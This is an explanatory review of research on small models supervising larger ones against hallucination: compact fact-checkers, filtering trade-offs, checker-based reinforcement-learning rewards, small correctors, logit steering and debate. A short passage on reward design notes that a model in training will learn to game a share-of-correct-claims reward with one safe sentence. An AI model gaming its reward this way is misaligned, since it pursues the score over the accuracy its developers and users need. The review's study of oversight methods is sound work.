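Checking even a short text can take many judgments. According to Tang and colleagues, biographies of 110 to 150 words in one well-known test contain 26 to 41 claims each, so comparing every claim with five documents takes 130 to 205 judgments. Even if a large model were slightly better at checking, running it that often could cost more than writing the biography did, which is the main practical reason to use a small one.

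### How small checkers learn to read

People can label real hallucinations for training, but the work is slow and expensive. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 manufacture examples instead. One of their two methods starts from a claim and builds documents around it:

1. A model splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact that Austen was 35 when her first novel appeared, these could be that she was born in December 1775 and that the novel came out in October 1811.
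3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences in its own words. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents that each leave out one sentence. Most of them no longer support the claim, and another check by GPT-4 removes the exceptions.

The checker therefore receives the same claim paired with nearly identical documents and opposite labels, and it can only classify both pairs correctly by using the details that differ. The second method starts from human-written documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage, then the researchers delete sentences from the passage and determine which parts of the summary the remaining text no longer supports.

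The team used these methods to produce 14,000 examples and added 21,000 from an older dataset. The best resulting model had 770 million parameters. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that the same team assembled from ten datasets with human labels, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%. Running the small model on all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

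Size alone did not produce this result. An 11-billion-parameter checker trained on older data scored only 61.0% on the same benchmark.

More recent checkers improve on the same method. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from Llama 3.1 8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters. They had a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge claims from public datasets and explain its verdicts. They discarded every example where its verdict disagreed with the existing label, then kept only those whose explanation made the small model more confident in the correct label. They fine-tuned the small model on these examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They gave it one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation enabled an 8-billion-parameter model not trained for this task to reach the correct verdict too.

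So small checkers get part of their skill from training examples written by larger models. This hardly matters to a developer, who pays for the large model's work only once. But it weakens the analogy with superalignment, because people supervising a superhuman system would have no trustworthy, more capable system to write such examples.

### How small checkers compare with large models

Si and colleagues tested their checker on twelve datasets, eleven of them from a later version of LLM-AggreFact. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck and two other specialised checkers, FactCG and ClearCheck. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100, fall with both missed errors and false alarms, and give supported and unsupported claims equal weight.

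| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | not public | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | not public | 83.0 |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 80.7 |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 80.1 |
| FactCG | 0.4 billion | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training as a checker | 8 billion | 56.3 |

Checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. In the last row, the small model without special training was barely better than chance, so checking is not easy for small models in general, but it is a narrow skill they can learn. A 3-billion-parameter version of FaithLens still reached 83.4, about level with GPT-4.1.

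*From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar result on another benchmark, HaluBench. Its 4-billion-parameter checker scored 79.7, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 75.4 but behind Qwen3-32B, a general model with eight times as many parameters, at 81.7. Qwen3-32B took about 2.2 times as long as the checker.

Differences of a point or two between checkers probably mean little, because the benchmarks contain errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, used several large models to flag suspicious labels, and then inspected the flagged cases by hand. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 debatable ones, about 16% of the sample. MiniCheck ranked second among nine models on the original data but fifth on the cleaned data, where OpenAI's o1 and two other larger models overtook it. Si and colleagues used the cleaned data.

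Seo and colleagues also found that nearly all the large models did better when the prompt included nine worked examples. With these examples, o1 scored 88.7, the highest of any model they tested. Comparisons that give a large model only an instruction, without examples, may therefore overstate how well the small checker performs relative to the large model.

The most recent comparison, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026), tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models of 2026, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev is a cheap commercial model that outputs a verdict and a probability but no text. Its price suggests that it is small, although price is only a rough guide to size. Balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets, was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims and Astra cost $8.93, 187 times as much. Letting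 Astra reason for longer raised its score by only 0.3 points.

The sample is too small to show that the two are equally good, since the data are compatible with a gap of about five points in either direction. Their averages are similar, but they tend to make different errors. Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims, against 14.1% for Astra, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. But Astra rejected more of the supported claims, about 27% against about 18% for Jev, as calculated from the published figures. Which is the better checker depends on whether a missed error or a false alarm does more harm.

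### What filtering does to an answer

Suppose a large model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A checker catches 80 of the false claims but also flags 90 of the 900 true ones. If the system deletes everything the checker flags, 830 claims remain, and 20 of them are false. The share of false claims falls from 10% to 2.4%, but the system also loses a tenth of the true claims.

In general, if *f* is the share of false claims, *m* the share of false claims that the checker misses and *w* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, the share of false claims after filtering is

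*f* · *m* / (*f* · *m* + (1 − *f*) · (1 − *w*))

We can put the error rates of Jev and GPT-6 Astra into this formula, on the assumption that they would be the same on these 1,000 claims as on the benchmark and that the evidence supports every true claim and no false one:

| Checker | False claims left | True claims lost | False share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker in the example | 20 | 90 | 2.4% |
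| Jev | about 23 | about 164 | about 3.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 14 | about 239 | about 2.1% |

Both real checkers remove most of the false claims. The cheap one removes nearly as many as the expensive one and deletes fewer true claims, but both delete far more true claims than false ones. If the system showed Jev's flags to a reader instead of deleting the claims, about two thirds would be false alarms, and the reader might soon start ignoring the flags.

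This problem gets worse as the supervised model improves. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 claims are false and that the checker in the first example keeps its error rates. It now removes 16 false claims and 98 true ones, or about six true claims for each false one, up from roughly one earlier. A checker that is accurate enough for a model that often makes false claims may therefore do more harm than good when the model rarely makes them, unless the checker improves too.

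Developers can adjust this trade-off by moving the threshold, or by trusting the checker only when it is confident. Do Rosario and Atef found that when they counted only Jev's most confident verdicts, it passed 2.1% of the unsupported claims. But these verdicts covered only 35% of all claims, so developers need another way to check the rest.

They therefore simulated a system that keeps Jev's confident verdicts and sends the other claims to Astra. Its balanced accuracy was 74.1%, about the same as Astra's, and it cost $2.92 per thousand claims, a third of Astra's cost. But sending a similar number of randomly chosen claims to Astra worked just as well, so selecting them by Jev's confidence had no measurable benefit. The combined system also still accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims. Adding a second checker helps only so much because the two make many of the same mistakes. Both were wrong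 on 66 claims, about three times as many as we would expect if their errors were unrelated.

### The checker's verdict as a reward

Filtering does not change the large model, so the checker has to run on every answer. Developers can instead train the large model with reinforcement learning, using the checker's scores as the reward. The trained model then runs without the checker.

An obvious reward is the share of claims in an answer that the evidence supports. But a single safe sentence can score as well on this measure as a page of fifty correct facts, and a model in training will find that out. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore used a reward with three parts:

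*R* = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* · log(1 + *F*) + *μ* · *B*

*F* is the number of correct claims and *T* the number of all claims, so the first part is roughly the share of claims that are correct. The second part rewards detail. *B* is 1 if a model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. This part discourages true but irrelevant answers. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much the last two parts count. On six benchmarks that call for long answers, training with this reward lowered the share of wrong claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points, while the number of correct claims rose by 23%.

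The checking took a lot of computation, though. The team, mostly at Meta, used a pool of 70-billion-parameter models to split the answers and judge the claims. An existing version of the procedure took two minutes per answer, and the team had to rebuild it to bring the time below five seconds.

An October 2025 study by Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, simplified the reward. It is 1 if the checker finds no error anywhere in the answer and 0 if it finds one. The researchers call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward, and it works as follows:

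1. Before training, they collect questions that people really asked chatbots and save up to ten web pages for each. They drop questions for which they find fewer than three.
2. The model in training writes several answers to a question.
3. For each answer, a search program selects the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
4. The checker reads the question, the whole answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
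5. Training favours the answers without contradictions. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model keeps it from simply writing very short answers.

They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared the new reward with one based on the share of correct claims. The table gives the percentage of wrong claims in long answers. For short answers, it gives the percentage of all questions that the model answered wrongly when it could say "I don't know".

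| Model and type of answer | Before training | Share-of-claims reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, long answers | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| 8 billion, short answers | 60.6 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
| 4 billion, long answers | 66.2 | 46.9 | 37.7 |
| 4 billion, short answers | 68.7 | 62.2 | 41.9 |

The larger model seems to have learned to filter itself. In its biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. This is a much better trade-off than any of the filters above achieved. On short questions, much of the improvement came from answering "I don't know", which the reward counts as error-free. The training did not add knowledge. When the researchers made the model guess on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects, it got 20.2% right before training and 20.6% after.

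The binary reward also did less damage to other abilities. On a test of general helpfulness, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with the share-of-claims reward. In *MARCH* (2026), where an 8-billion-parameter model checks its own answers, an all-or-nothing reward also led to a higher average score than a graded one (59.0 versus 51.9).

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried a judge that rated the overall quality of each answer from 0 to 10 without any documents. With this reward, the share of wrong claims in the larger model's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. The judge rewarded detail more than accuracy, so this was not a pure test of checking from memory. The result fits the earlier finding that training for general answer quality can increase hallucination.

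However, the checker in the binary-reward study was Qwen3-32B, which is four and eight times as large as the two models it trained. The study shows that training with a checker that has documents can greatly reduce hallucination, but not that a small supervisor can achieve this.

### Rewards from checkers smaller than the model

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for small supervisors in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. They trained models with 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters that reason in writing before they answer questions about a supplied text. Before training, the larger model faithfully answered 67% of the questions in a set about news articles, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning were free of unsupported sentences. Rewarding correct final answers would therefore have reinforced a lot of bad reasoning.

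HHEM-2.1, an existing classifier whose open version has well under half a billion parameters, served as the checker because it performed better overall than Qwen3-8B. When the final answer was correct, each sentence of the reasoning received +1 if the text supported it and −1 if not. When the checker found an unsupported sentence, the system also cut off the reasoning just before it and had the model continue from there, so that training could compare a good continuation with a bad one.

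Across five datasets, the share of faithful answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 66.2% to 79.8% after training with the checker. Most of this improvement may not be due to the checker, because ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer reached 77.3%. Accuracy, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, differed much more between the two methods. It rose from 44.9 to 62.3 with the checker but fell to 38.7 without it.

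Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, had earlier used a similar reward to train models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning. They explain that scoring single sentences might help when a model always gives the same wrong answer. A reward for correct answers is then always zero and can't guide training, but scores for each sentence still distinguish better reasoning from worse. Nie and colleagues say they followed this study in using HHEM-2.1, which would make their checker far smaller than the models they trained.

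Work on other tasks also suggests that a reward model can be fairly small. *LongR* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason over long documents, with a frozen verifier supplying part of the reward. The model scored 34.6 with a 1.7-billion-parameter verifier, 36.2 with a 4-billion one and 36.8 with a 32-billion one, so most of the gain from a larger verifier came from the step to 4 billion. *VerIF* (2025), which studies instruction following, trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier to imitate a 32-billion one. The small verifier was competitive with the large one as a source of reward and needed one graphics processor, whereas the large one had been run on eight.

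| Study | Model in training | Checker | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | 32 billion | Factual errors |
| Nie and colleagues | 0.6 and 1.5 billion | HHEM-2.1 (open version under 0.5 billion) | Faithfulness to a supplied text |
| Li and Ng | 7 and 8 billion | HHEM-2.1, according to Nie and colleagues | Hallucination and mathematics |
| *LongR* | 8 billion | 4 billion | Reasoning over long documents |
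| *VerIF* | 8 billion | 7 billion | Following instructions |

Only the studies with HHEM-2.1 both measured hallucination and used a checker smaller than the model being trained. All the trained models in the table are also small by current standards. A checker with half a billion parameters may catch the mistakes of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which are often crude, but miss the subtler errors of a leading model.

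### When the evidence is missing or wrong

The argument depends on the checker having evidence to read. Some questions have no written answer, and for others the search program may not find it. The checker then has to rely on its memory, which reading evidence was meant to avoid. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues consider even the best language models unreliable at judging long answers without evidence, because the judges hallucinate too. The binary-reward study sensibly dropped questions with fewer than three web pages, but this also excluded the subjects with the least evidence from training.

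MiniCheck and similar checkers count a claim as unsupported if the documents do not mention it. The binary reward checks only for contradictions, so it lets such a claim pass. Suppose an answer says that an obscure composer once taught at a village school, and none of the pages mentions this. The strict rule would delete the claim even if it is true, and the lenient rule would reward it even if the model made it up. The strict rule makes more sense for summarizing a contract, because the summary should include only what the contract contains. The choice is harder for open questions, because failing to find a claim in the documents is only weak evidence that it is false.

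In the binary-reward study's final evaluation of long answers, Chen, Asai and colleagues counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it, so the lenient rule does not explain away the study's results.

A checker can also approve a false claim if it reads the evidence correctly but the evidence is wrong. In Tang and colleagues' design, a claim passes if at least one document supports it, so a single inaccurate page is enough. The benchmarks do not penalise this because they test only whether the document supports the claim. Developers can restrict the search to trusted sources, which helps but leaves more claims without any evidence. A high score on LLM-AggreFact is therefore direct evidence that a checker can detect statements unfaithful to a document. Detecting factual errors also requires the search to find accurate evidence, which the score does not measure.

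Reading also takes more knowledge than the argument implies. In one of the debatable cases that Seo and colleagues found, a checker had to know that the "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club to reach the right verdict. Unstated knowledge of this kind, such as the fact that H₂O is water, was the main source of ambiguity in about a fifth of these cases. A small model will have learned most such facts, but it may struggle in specialised fields, where texts leave more unstated.

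### Claims that take several steps, and errors in splitting

Small checkers are weakest when checking a claim takes several steps of reasoning. Seo and colleagues divided their cleaned examples by source and compared the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck with o1. On ordinary claims from LLM-AggreFact, the scores were close, with MiniCheck at 82.0 and o1 at 85.4. On HoVer, which requires connecting facts from several Wikipedia articles, they were 74.9 and 85.3. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data, they were 59.3 and 75.1.

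The researchers then tried to close the gap with better training data. A large model extracted a fact from a Wikipedia article, asked a question about it, answered the question from another article, and repeated the process to form a chain. From these chains, the researchers built claims that a reader can verify only by combining several documents. They made unsupported versions by removing some of the documents or changing a detail in the claim. ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with these examples, scored 81.0 on HoVer and 66.0 on CoverBench, compared with 75.6 and 58.5 without them.

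On HoVer, the newer FaithLens has since matched GPT-5.2, with both scoring 82.9, so training can apparently teach a small model to connect a few facts. The gap on CoverBench is harder to dismiss. ClearCheck remained nine points behind o1 there, and the claims people most want checked in finance or medicine may be more like those in CoverBench than those in a news summary.

A checker can also fail because of how the answer was split into claims. If a model splits "The minister resigned because of the audit" into "The minister resigned" and "There was an audit", both claims may pass even if the audit had nothing to do with the resignation. Other claims are unclear without the rest of the answer. Seo and colleagues set aside about 42% of the examples when preparing their data because a model judged the claim unclear or impossible to verify by itself. One of these claims was "This is not considered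 overpopulation", where the reader can't tell what "this" refers to.

The usual remedy is to rewrite such claims so that they stand alone, but when Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 do this for seven datasets, their best checker's score fell slightly, from 74.7% to 74.1%. They still expect rewriting to matter when a system has to search for evidence, because a search for "this" finds nothing useful. Developers can also train a model just for the splitting, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that needs little enough compute to run during reinforcement learning.

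A simpler reply is to split answers into larger pieces, checking whole sentences instead of single facts. In the two main comparisons, splitting sentences further lowered the score of MiniCheck's best 2024 model from 74.7% to 73.3% and raised that of FaithLens only from 86.4 to 86.6. Tang and colleagues estimate that this extra splitting takes two to four times as much computation. With the binary reward, the checker reads the entire answer at once, which made reward computation two to four times faster than scoring separate claims. A single verdict on a long answer is enough for a reward, but not for a filter that has to delete false claims, because it does not identify which claim is false.

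## The view that a small model can correct or steer a large one

Correcting or steering a large model is harder than checking its output. If a large model writes that Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia, the small model has to replace "Jeddah" with "Riyadh", or at least push the large model towards "Riyadh" as it writes.

The case for using a small model to correct a large one is that editing a draft takes less ability than writing one. The large model has already supplied the facts and the prose, so the small model only has to learn how good answers usually differ from bad ones. This is plausible for faults of behaviour, such as rudeness or false confidence, but less so for a wrong date in a biography, because learning to fix one date does not help with the next.

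### Audrey Tang's proposal

The Public Digital Innovation Space (PDIS), a Taiwanese government team, has published a version of the idea for general readers on its website. Its *Can Superalignment help AI safety?* suggests that a small AI trained on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could "calibrate a larger AI model's alignment". "Calibrate" here means bringing the larger model's behaviour into line with agreed norms, not matching its confidence to its accuracy.

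The article has no byline or date, but Audrey Tang apparently wrote it. Its author worked with Apple's Siri team from 2010 to 2016, and Tang has described spending six years with that team before joining Taiwan's cabinet in 2016. The article discusses superalignment and calls Ilya Sutskever OpenAI's chief scientist, so it probably appeared between July 2023 and May 2024.

Its claim about the Declaration concerns values. A small model trained on that text could learn to object when a larger model recommends denying someone a fair trial, but it could not learn from it the date Jane Austen finished a manuscript.

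The article describes superalignment as using existing AI systems to do most of the work of fine-tuning, while the human acts like a judge who relies on expert lawyers. It says that fine-tuning should discourage made-up answers, and that a model should say when an answer has no basis in its training material. PDIS predicts that investors will come to avoid AI systems that hallucinate often, and that the market will then favour more reliable ones.

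The article does not explain how a model that has learned the Declaration would reduce hallucination. On the most charitable reading, "admit what you don't know" is itself a norm, which a small model can learn as well as a large one. But to apply this norm to a particular answer, the small model needs some indication of whether the large model had learned the relevant facts, and no statement of principles can provide that.

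Tang still supports the part about values. In a conversation at the AI+ Expo (Wang, Tang and Lee, 2026), Tang praised a small model that can check an AI's decision against rules approved in advance. The model comes from OpenAI and ROOST, a project for open online-safety tools. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model classifies text according to a written policy that the user supplies. Tang has said the model is small enough to run on a laptop. It resembles a checker that reads a document, since the policy contains most of the information it needs.

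For factual accuracy, Tang now recommends using small models in place of large ones. In a talk at Oxford, Tang (2026) argued that communities should train narrow models for jobs such as transcribing and summarising a discussion, and said that these models "suffer far less from hallucination". Tang has also cited unnamed studies in which tiny models hallucinated less than large ones, and argues that small models' internal workings are easier to inspect for signs of hallucination.

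Some small models have low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, though probably because they decline most questions. Summarizing and translating also require little knowledge of the world. But if a community replaces its large model with a small one, it loses the large model's knowledge, and the small model has no large model to supervise. In another conversation, Tang treated the choice between a local model that works with a larger AI and one that works alone as an engineering problem.

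### Training a small model to rewrite answers

A team at Peking University tested correction directly. Ji, Chen and colleagues, in *Aligner* (2024), trained small models to rewrite the answers of other models:

1. They collected about 27,000 questions and had several public models answer them.
2. GPT-4, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and human annotators revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. They left answers that were already good unchanged.
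3. The researchers first trained the small model to copy answers word for word.
4. They then trained it to turn each original answer into the revised one.

The last step minimises the average of −log *μ*(*c* | *q*, *o*), where *μ* is the probability that the small model gives to the revised answer *c*, given the question *q* and the original answer *o*. The copying stage improved the final result, presumably because it taught the model to leave most of the text unchanged.

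The trained corrector needs only the question and the answer, so it also works on models whose parameters are not public. The team built correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each to 11 models, from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4.

For the 7-billion-parameter corrector, the paper's summary gives average improvements of 68.9% in helpfulness and 22.8% in harmlessness. These are not improvements in the ordinary sense. GPT-4 and human annotators compared each rewritten answer with the original, and the score is

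100 × (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

The 68.9% seems to be the average of 82.5% for empathy in emotional conversations and 55.2% for dialogue summaries. The average helpfulness score on two sets of questions about harmful subjects was 21.9%.

Neither figure measures hallucination. Ji and colleagues measured that only with TruthfulQA, the test of common human falsehoods, and apparently calculated the change in accuracy. The table gives their results for five of the models and the average for all 11.

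| Model corrected | 2-billion corrector | 7-billion corrector | 13-billion corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.7% | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| Claude 2 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | +10.8% | +9.1% | +10.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | +10.0% | +11.8% | +16.9% |
| Average of all 11 | +4.5% | +4.0% | +6.0% |

For the three commercial models, the strongest in the test, the average change was about 0.3% with every size of corrector. Almost all of the benefit went to weaker models. GPT-4 wrote some of the revisions used in training, so the correctors may have passed some of its knowledge and caution on to the weaker models while adding little to GPT-4's own answers.

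The best case for small supervisors is Llama 2 70B Chat, whose TruthfulQA score rose by 10.8% with a corrector of 2 billion parameters, roughly one-thirtieth its size. However, an evasive answer can count as true on TruthfulQA, so it is unclear from the score alone whether the corrector fixed facts or made the wording more cautious. Ji and colleagues describe the method as "effectively reducing hallucination" in the paper's summary, but in the results section they conclude only that it does not add hallucinations.

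They also had some of the large models revise their own answers. When GPT-4 criticised and rewrote its own answers, it scored 26.6% on helpfulness, compared with 17.5% for the 7-billion-parameter corrector. The small corrector did better on harmlessness, at 26.9% against 15.3%. For GPT-4, at least, the small model was more useful for enforcing norms than for improving content.

To avoid running a corrector on every answer, the team also tried using the corrector's rewrites as training labels. A 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on answers rewritten by a small corrector scored 8.2% for helpfulness and 61.6% for harmlessness. Two kinds of preference training made a 7-billion-parameter model safer but much less helpful, because it gave cautious answers with little information. The team did not report TruthfulQA results for these trained models.

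### Steering the choice of each word

A small model can also intervene while the large one is writing. At each step, a language model gives a score to every word it could write next (strictly, every fragment of a word), and words with higher scores are more likely to appear. One way to steer it is to run two small models on the same text, one trained to be truthful and one trained to hallucinate, and add the difference between their scores to the large model's:

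*s*(*w*) = *L*(*w*) + *T*(*w*) − *H*(*w*)

*L*(*w*), *T*(*w*) and *H*(*w*) are the scores that the large, truthful and hallucinating models give to the word *w*. The probability of each word is then *e*^*s*(*w*) divided by the sum of the same quantity for all words.

Suppose that the large model has written "The capital of Saudi Arabia is" and is choosing among three words:

| Word | Large model | Truthful model | Hallucinating model | Combined score | Probability before | Probability after |
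|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 36% | 72% |
| Jeddah | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 59% | 26% |
| Mecca | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 5% | 2% |

The large model leaned towards Jeddah, but the small models' difference tips the choice to Riyadh.

One advantage of this method is that gaps in knowledge shared by both small models cancel out. If neither has learned a country's capital and both give the possible answers the same scores, the difference between their scores is zero and the large model's ranking of the answers doesn't change. A corrector that rewrites whole answers lacks this safeguard.

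Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues used the same arithmetic in their 2023 paper *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They compared a small model's scores before and after fine-tuning, and the difference captured what fine-tuning had changed. Adding this difference to the scores of a large pretrained model imitates fine-tuning that model without training it. They called this emulated fine-tuning.

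It also let them combine pretraining at one scale with fine-tuning at another, to find out what each contributes. More pretraining tended to make answers more factual, while fine-tuning at a larger scale tended to make them more helpful. If so, a small model is a poor source of missing facts. But it can change how a large model behaves while the large model keeps its knowledge.

Later work fits this division of labour. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), Liu, Han and colleagues steered large Llama 2 models with small ones in the same way. The steered models were more truthful on TruthfulQA than large models that had been fine-tuned directly, possibly because steering disturbs a model's knowledge less. The AA-Omniscience results suggest that larger models have more facts but are not more likely to admit when they don't know something, so using a small model to encourage such admissions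 is more promising than using it to supply facts.

### DSCC-HS

*DSCC-HS* (Zheng, 2025) applied steering to hallucination. Its two small models both started as copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. To create the training data, Zheng took 847 examples with human labels for factual accuracy and used GPT-4o mini to add rephrased questions and plausible false answers. Zheng trained one copy to hallucinate and then froze it. The other copy, the truthful model, went through three rounds of training.

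The two 1-billion-parameter models then steered Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, without changing the model itself. Running them alongside it adds roughly a quarter to the computation for each word.

Zheng measured accuracy on TruthfulQA and the quality of biographies that the system wrote. For the biographies, Zheng reported FActScore, which is the share of claims that are demonstrably correct, and separately the rate of incorrect information.

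| Set-up | TruthfulQA accuracy | Biographies: FActScore | Biographies: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 27.4% | 31.7 | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with two identical, untrained small models | 38.2% | 36.8 | 16.7% |
| The truthful small model alone | 41.0% | 39.0 | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the truthful model and an untrained one | 44.7% | 41.1 | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with the truthful and hallucinating models | 49.8% | 46.5 | 11.5% |

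At face value, this is the strongest evidence that small models can steer a larger one away from factual errors. The full system also beat DoLa, which needs no second model and scored 34.3% on TruthfulQA.

In the second row of the table, the two models are identical, so the difference between their scores is zero for every word and Qwen3-8B should perform exactly as it does alone. But its accuracy rose by 10.7 percentage points, nearly half the gain of the full system. Something other than steering, such as a difference in prompts or scoring, must have contributed.

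The third row is also surprising, because a model with 1 billion parameters, working alone, wrote more accurate biographies than one with 8 billion. Writing accurate biographies depends heavily on knowledge, which normally increases with model size.

The training formula raises another problem. If *b*, *t* and *h* are the lists of scores from the untrained, truthful and hallucinating models, training minimises

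‖*b* − *t*‖² − ‖*b* − *h*‖²

Only the truthful model changes during this stage, so the second term of the formula is a constant, and minimising the first term pulls the truthful model towards the untrained one. Zheng says instead that this training pushes the truthful model away from the untrained one, in the opposite direction to the hallucinating one. The formula does not include the correct answers, although Zheng uses them to choose the best version of the model after each round of training.

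The paper's most striking results, a factual consistency of 99.2% and a hallucination score of 0.8, add little evidence. The two numbers add up to 100 for every method Zheng tested, so they are effectively one measurement, and Qwen3-8B already had a consistency of 97% without steering. Someone would need to replicate DSCC-HS before a developer could rely on it.

### When the small model spoils a correct answer

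The main objection to correction and steering is that the small model may overwrite a truth it does not recognise. Suppose the large model scores Riyadh 2.0 and Jeddah 1.0 as the capital of Saudi Arabia, but the truthful small model has wrongly learned that it is Jeddah. Subtracting the other small model's scores from the truthful one's gives −1.0 for Riyadh and +0.5 for Jeddah. Adding these differences to the large model's scores gives 1.0 for Riyadh and 1.5 for Jeddah, so the system writes Jeddah. Steering cancels out ignorance that both small models share, but not a false belief that only the truthful one holds.

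As with filtering, the risk grows as the large model improves. If *a* is the share of answers it gets right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the corrector repairs and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*) · *r* − *a* · *s*

If a large model is right 60% of the time, a corrector that repairs a fifth of the errors can spoil up to 13% of the correct answers before it does more harm than good. If the large model is right 95% of the time, the limit is about 1%.

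The Aligner results mostly give a minimum for how often such harm occurs. The 1.2% fall for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, if it is in percentage points, means that the 7-billion-parameter corrector spoiled about ten more of the 817 answers than it repaired. The total spoiled could be much higher. GPT-3.5's change of 0.0% could mean that the corrector altered nothing important, or that it spoiled as many answers as it repaired.

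The helpfulness scores have the same limitation. GPT-4's average score of 17.5% could mean that the evaluators never preferred the original answer, or that they preferred it up to 41% of the time. On one set of questions, Llama 2 70B Chat scored −6.6%, so the evaluators must have found at least 6.6% of the rewritten answers less helpful than the originals.

The false alarm rates of Jev and GPT-6 Astra, about 18% and 27% of supported claims, measure the risk more directly. Suppose a corrector rewrites every claim that one of them flags, and the model being corrected makes claims that are 95% true. Even if the corrector repaired every false claim, it would reduce overall accuracy if it made more than about 5% of the true claims false. Most of the true claims it rewrote would therefore have to stay true, which is possible if the edits are light but would be difficult for a small model with less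 knowledge than the one it is correcting.

A corrector can also do harm by replacing an abstention with a guess. Ji and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes refused to answer and that their corrector improved these responses by adding information. They were testing helpfulness and harmlessness, where more information can be an improvement. If the corrector treated "I don't know" the same way, it would turn a sensible abstention into a hallucination. This would be especially damaging for a model like Gemini 4 Argon, which avoids errors largely by not answering.

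Developers can make a corrector edit less. Ji and colleagues found a pattern in the corrector's internal activity that controls how much it edits. By strengthening or weakening this pattern, they could shift the corrector gradually from copying the original answer to rewriting it heavily. A developer could choose lighter editing for a strong model, but a corrector that edits less will usually fix fewer errors.

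Ideally, the corrector would change only the answers that need it. For unfaithful statements, a developer can require the corrector to base each change on the supplied document. For factual errors where there is no document, the small model could propose a change and let the large model accept or reject it. That might work when the large model has learned the right answer but failed to give it. If neither model has learned it, the large model has no sound basis for deciding.

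## The view that a weak judge suffices when strong models must show their case

A small model that corrects a large one has to supply the answer itself, so it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A judge has an easier job. If strong models find the evidence and lay it out, a weaker model might recognise the right answer even when it could not have found it alone.

Most jurors, for example, couldn't uncover an accounting fraud themselves, but many can follow one after a prosecutor has explained the ledgers and a defence lawyer has attacked the weak points in the prosecutor's case. Each lawyer has a motive to expose what the other leaves out, so the jurors don't need to know where to look.

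The comparison with a court fails on evidence, because two language models arguing from memory have no exhibits and no witnesses who risk prison if they lie. They are also often copies of the same model, so a fact that one has not learned is missing from both.

### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Suppose the question is whether the capital of Saudi Arabia is Riyadh or Jeddah:

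1. The researchers assign "Riyadh" to one copy of a strong model and "Jeddah" to another.
2. Each copy writes an opening argument. The one defending Riyadh says that the government sits there. The one defending Jeddah says that foreign embassies were in Jeddah for decades, which is true.
3. Each copy reads the other's argument and replies. The Riyadh side points out that the embassies moved to Riyadh in the 1980s. It adds that embassies don't make a capital anyway, since those in the Netherlands are in The Hague and the capital is Amsterdam.
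4. After a fixed number of rounds, often three, a weaker judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.
5. If the developers use debate for training, the judge's choice becomes the reward, so the model learns to argue in ways that win.

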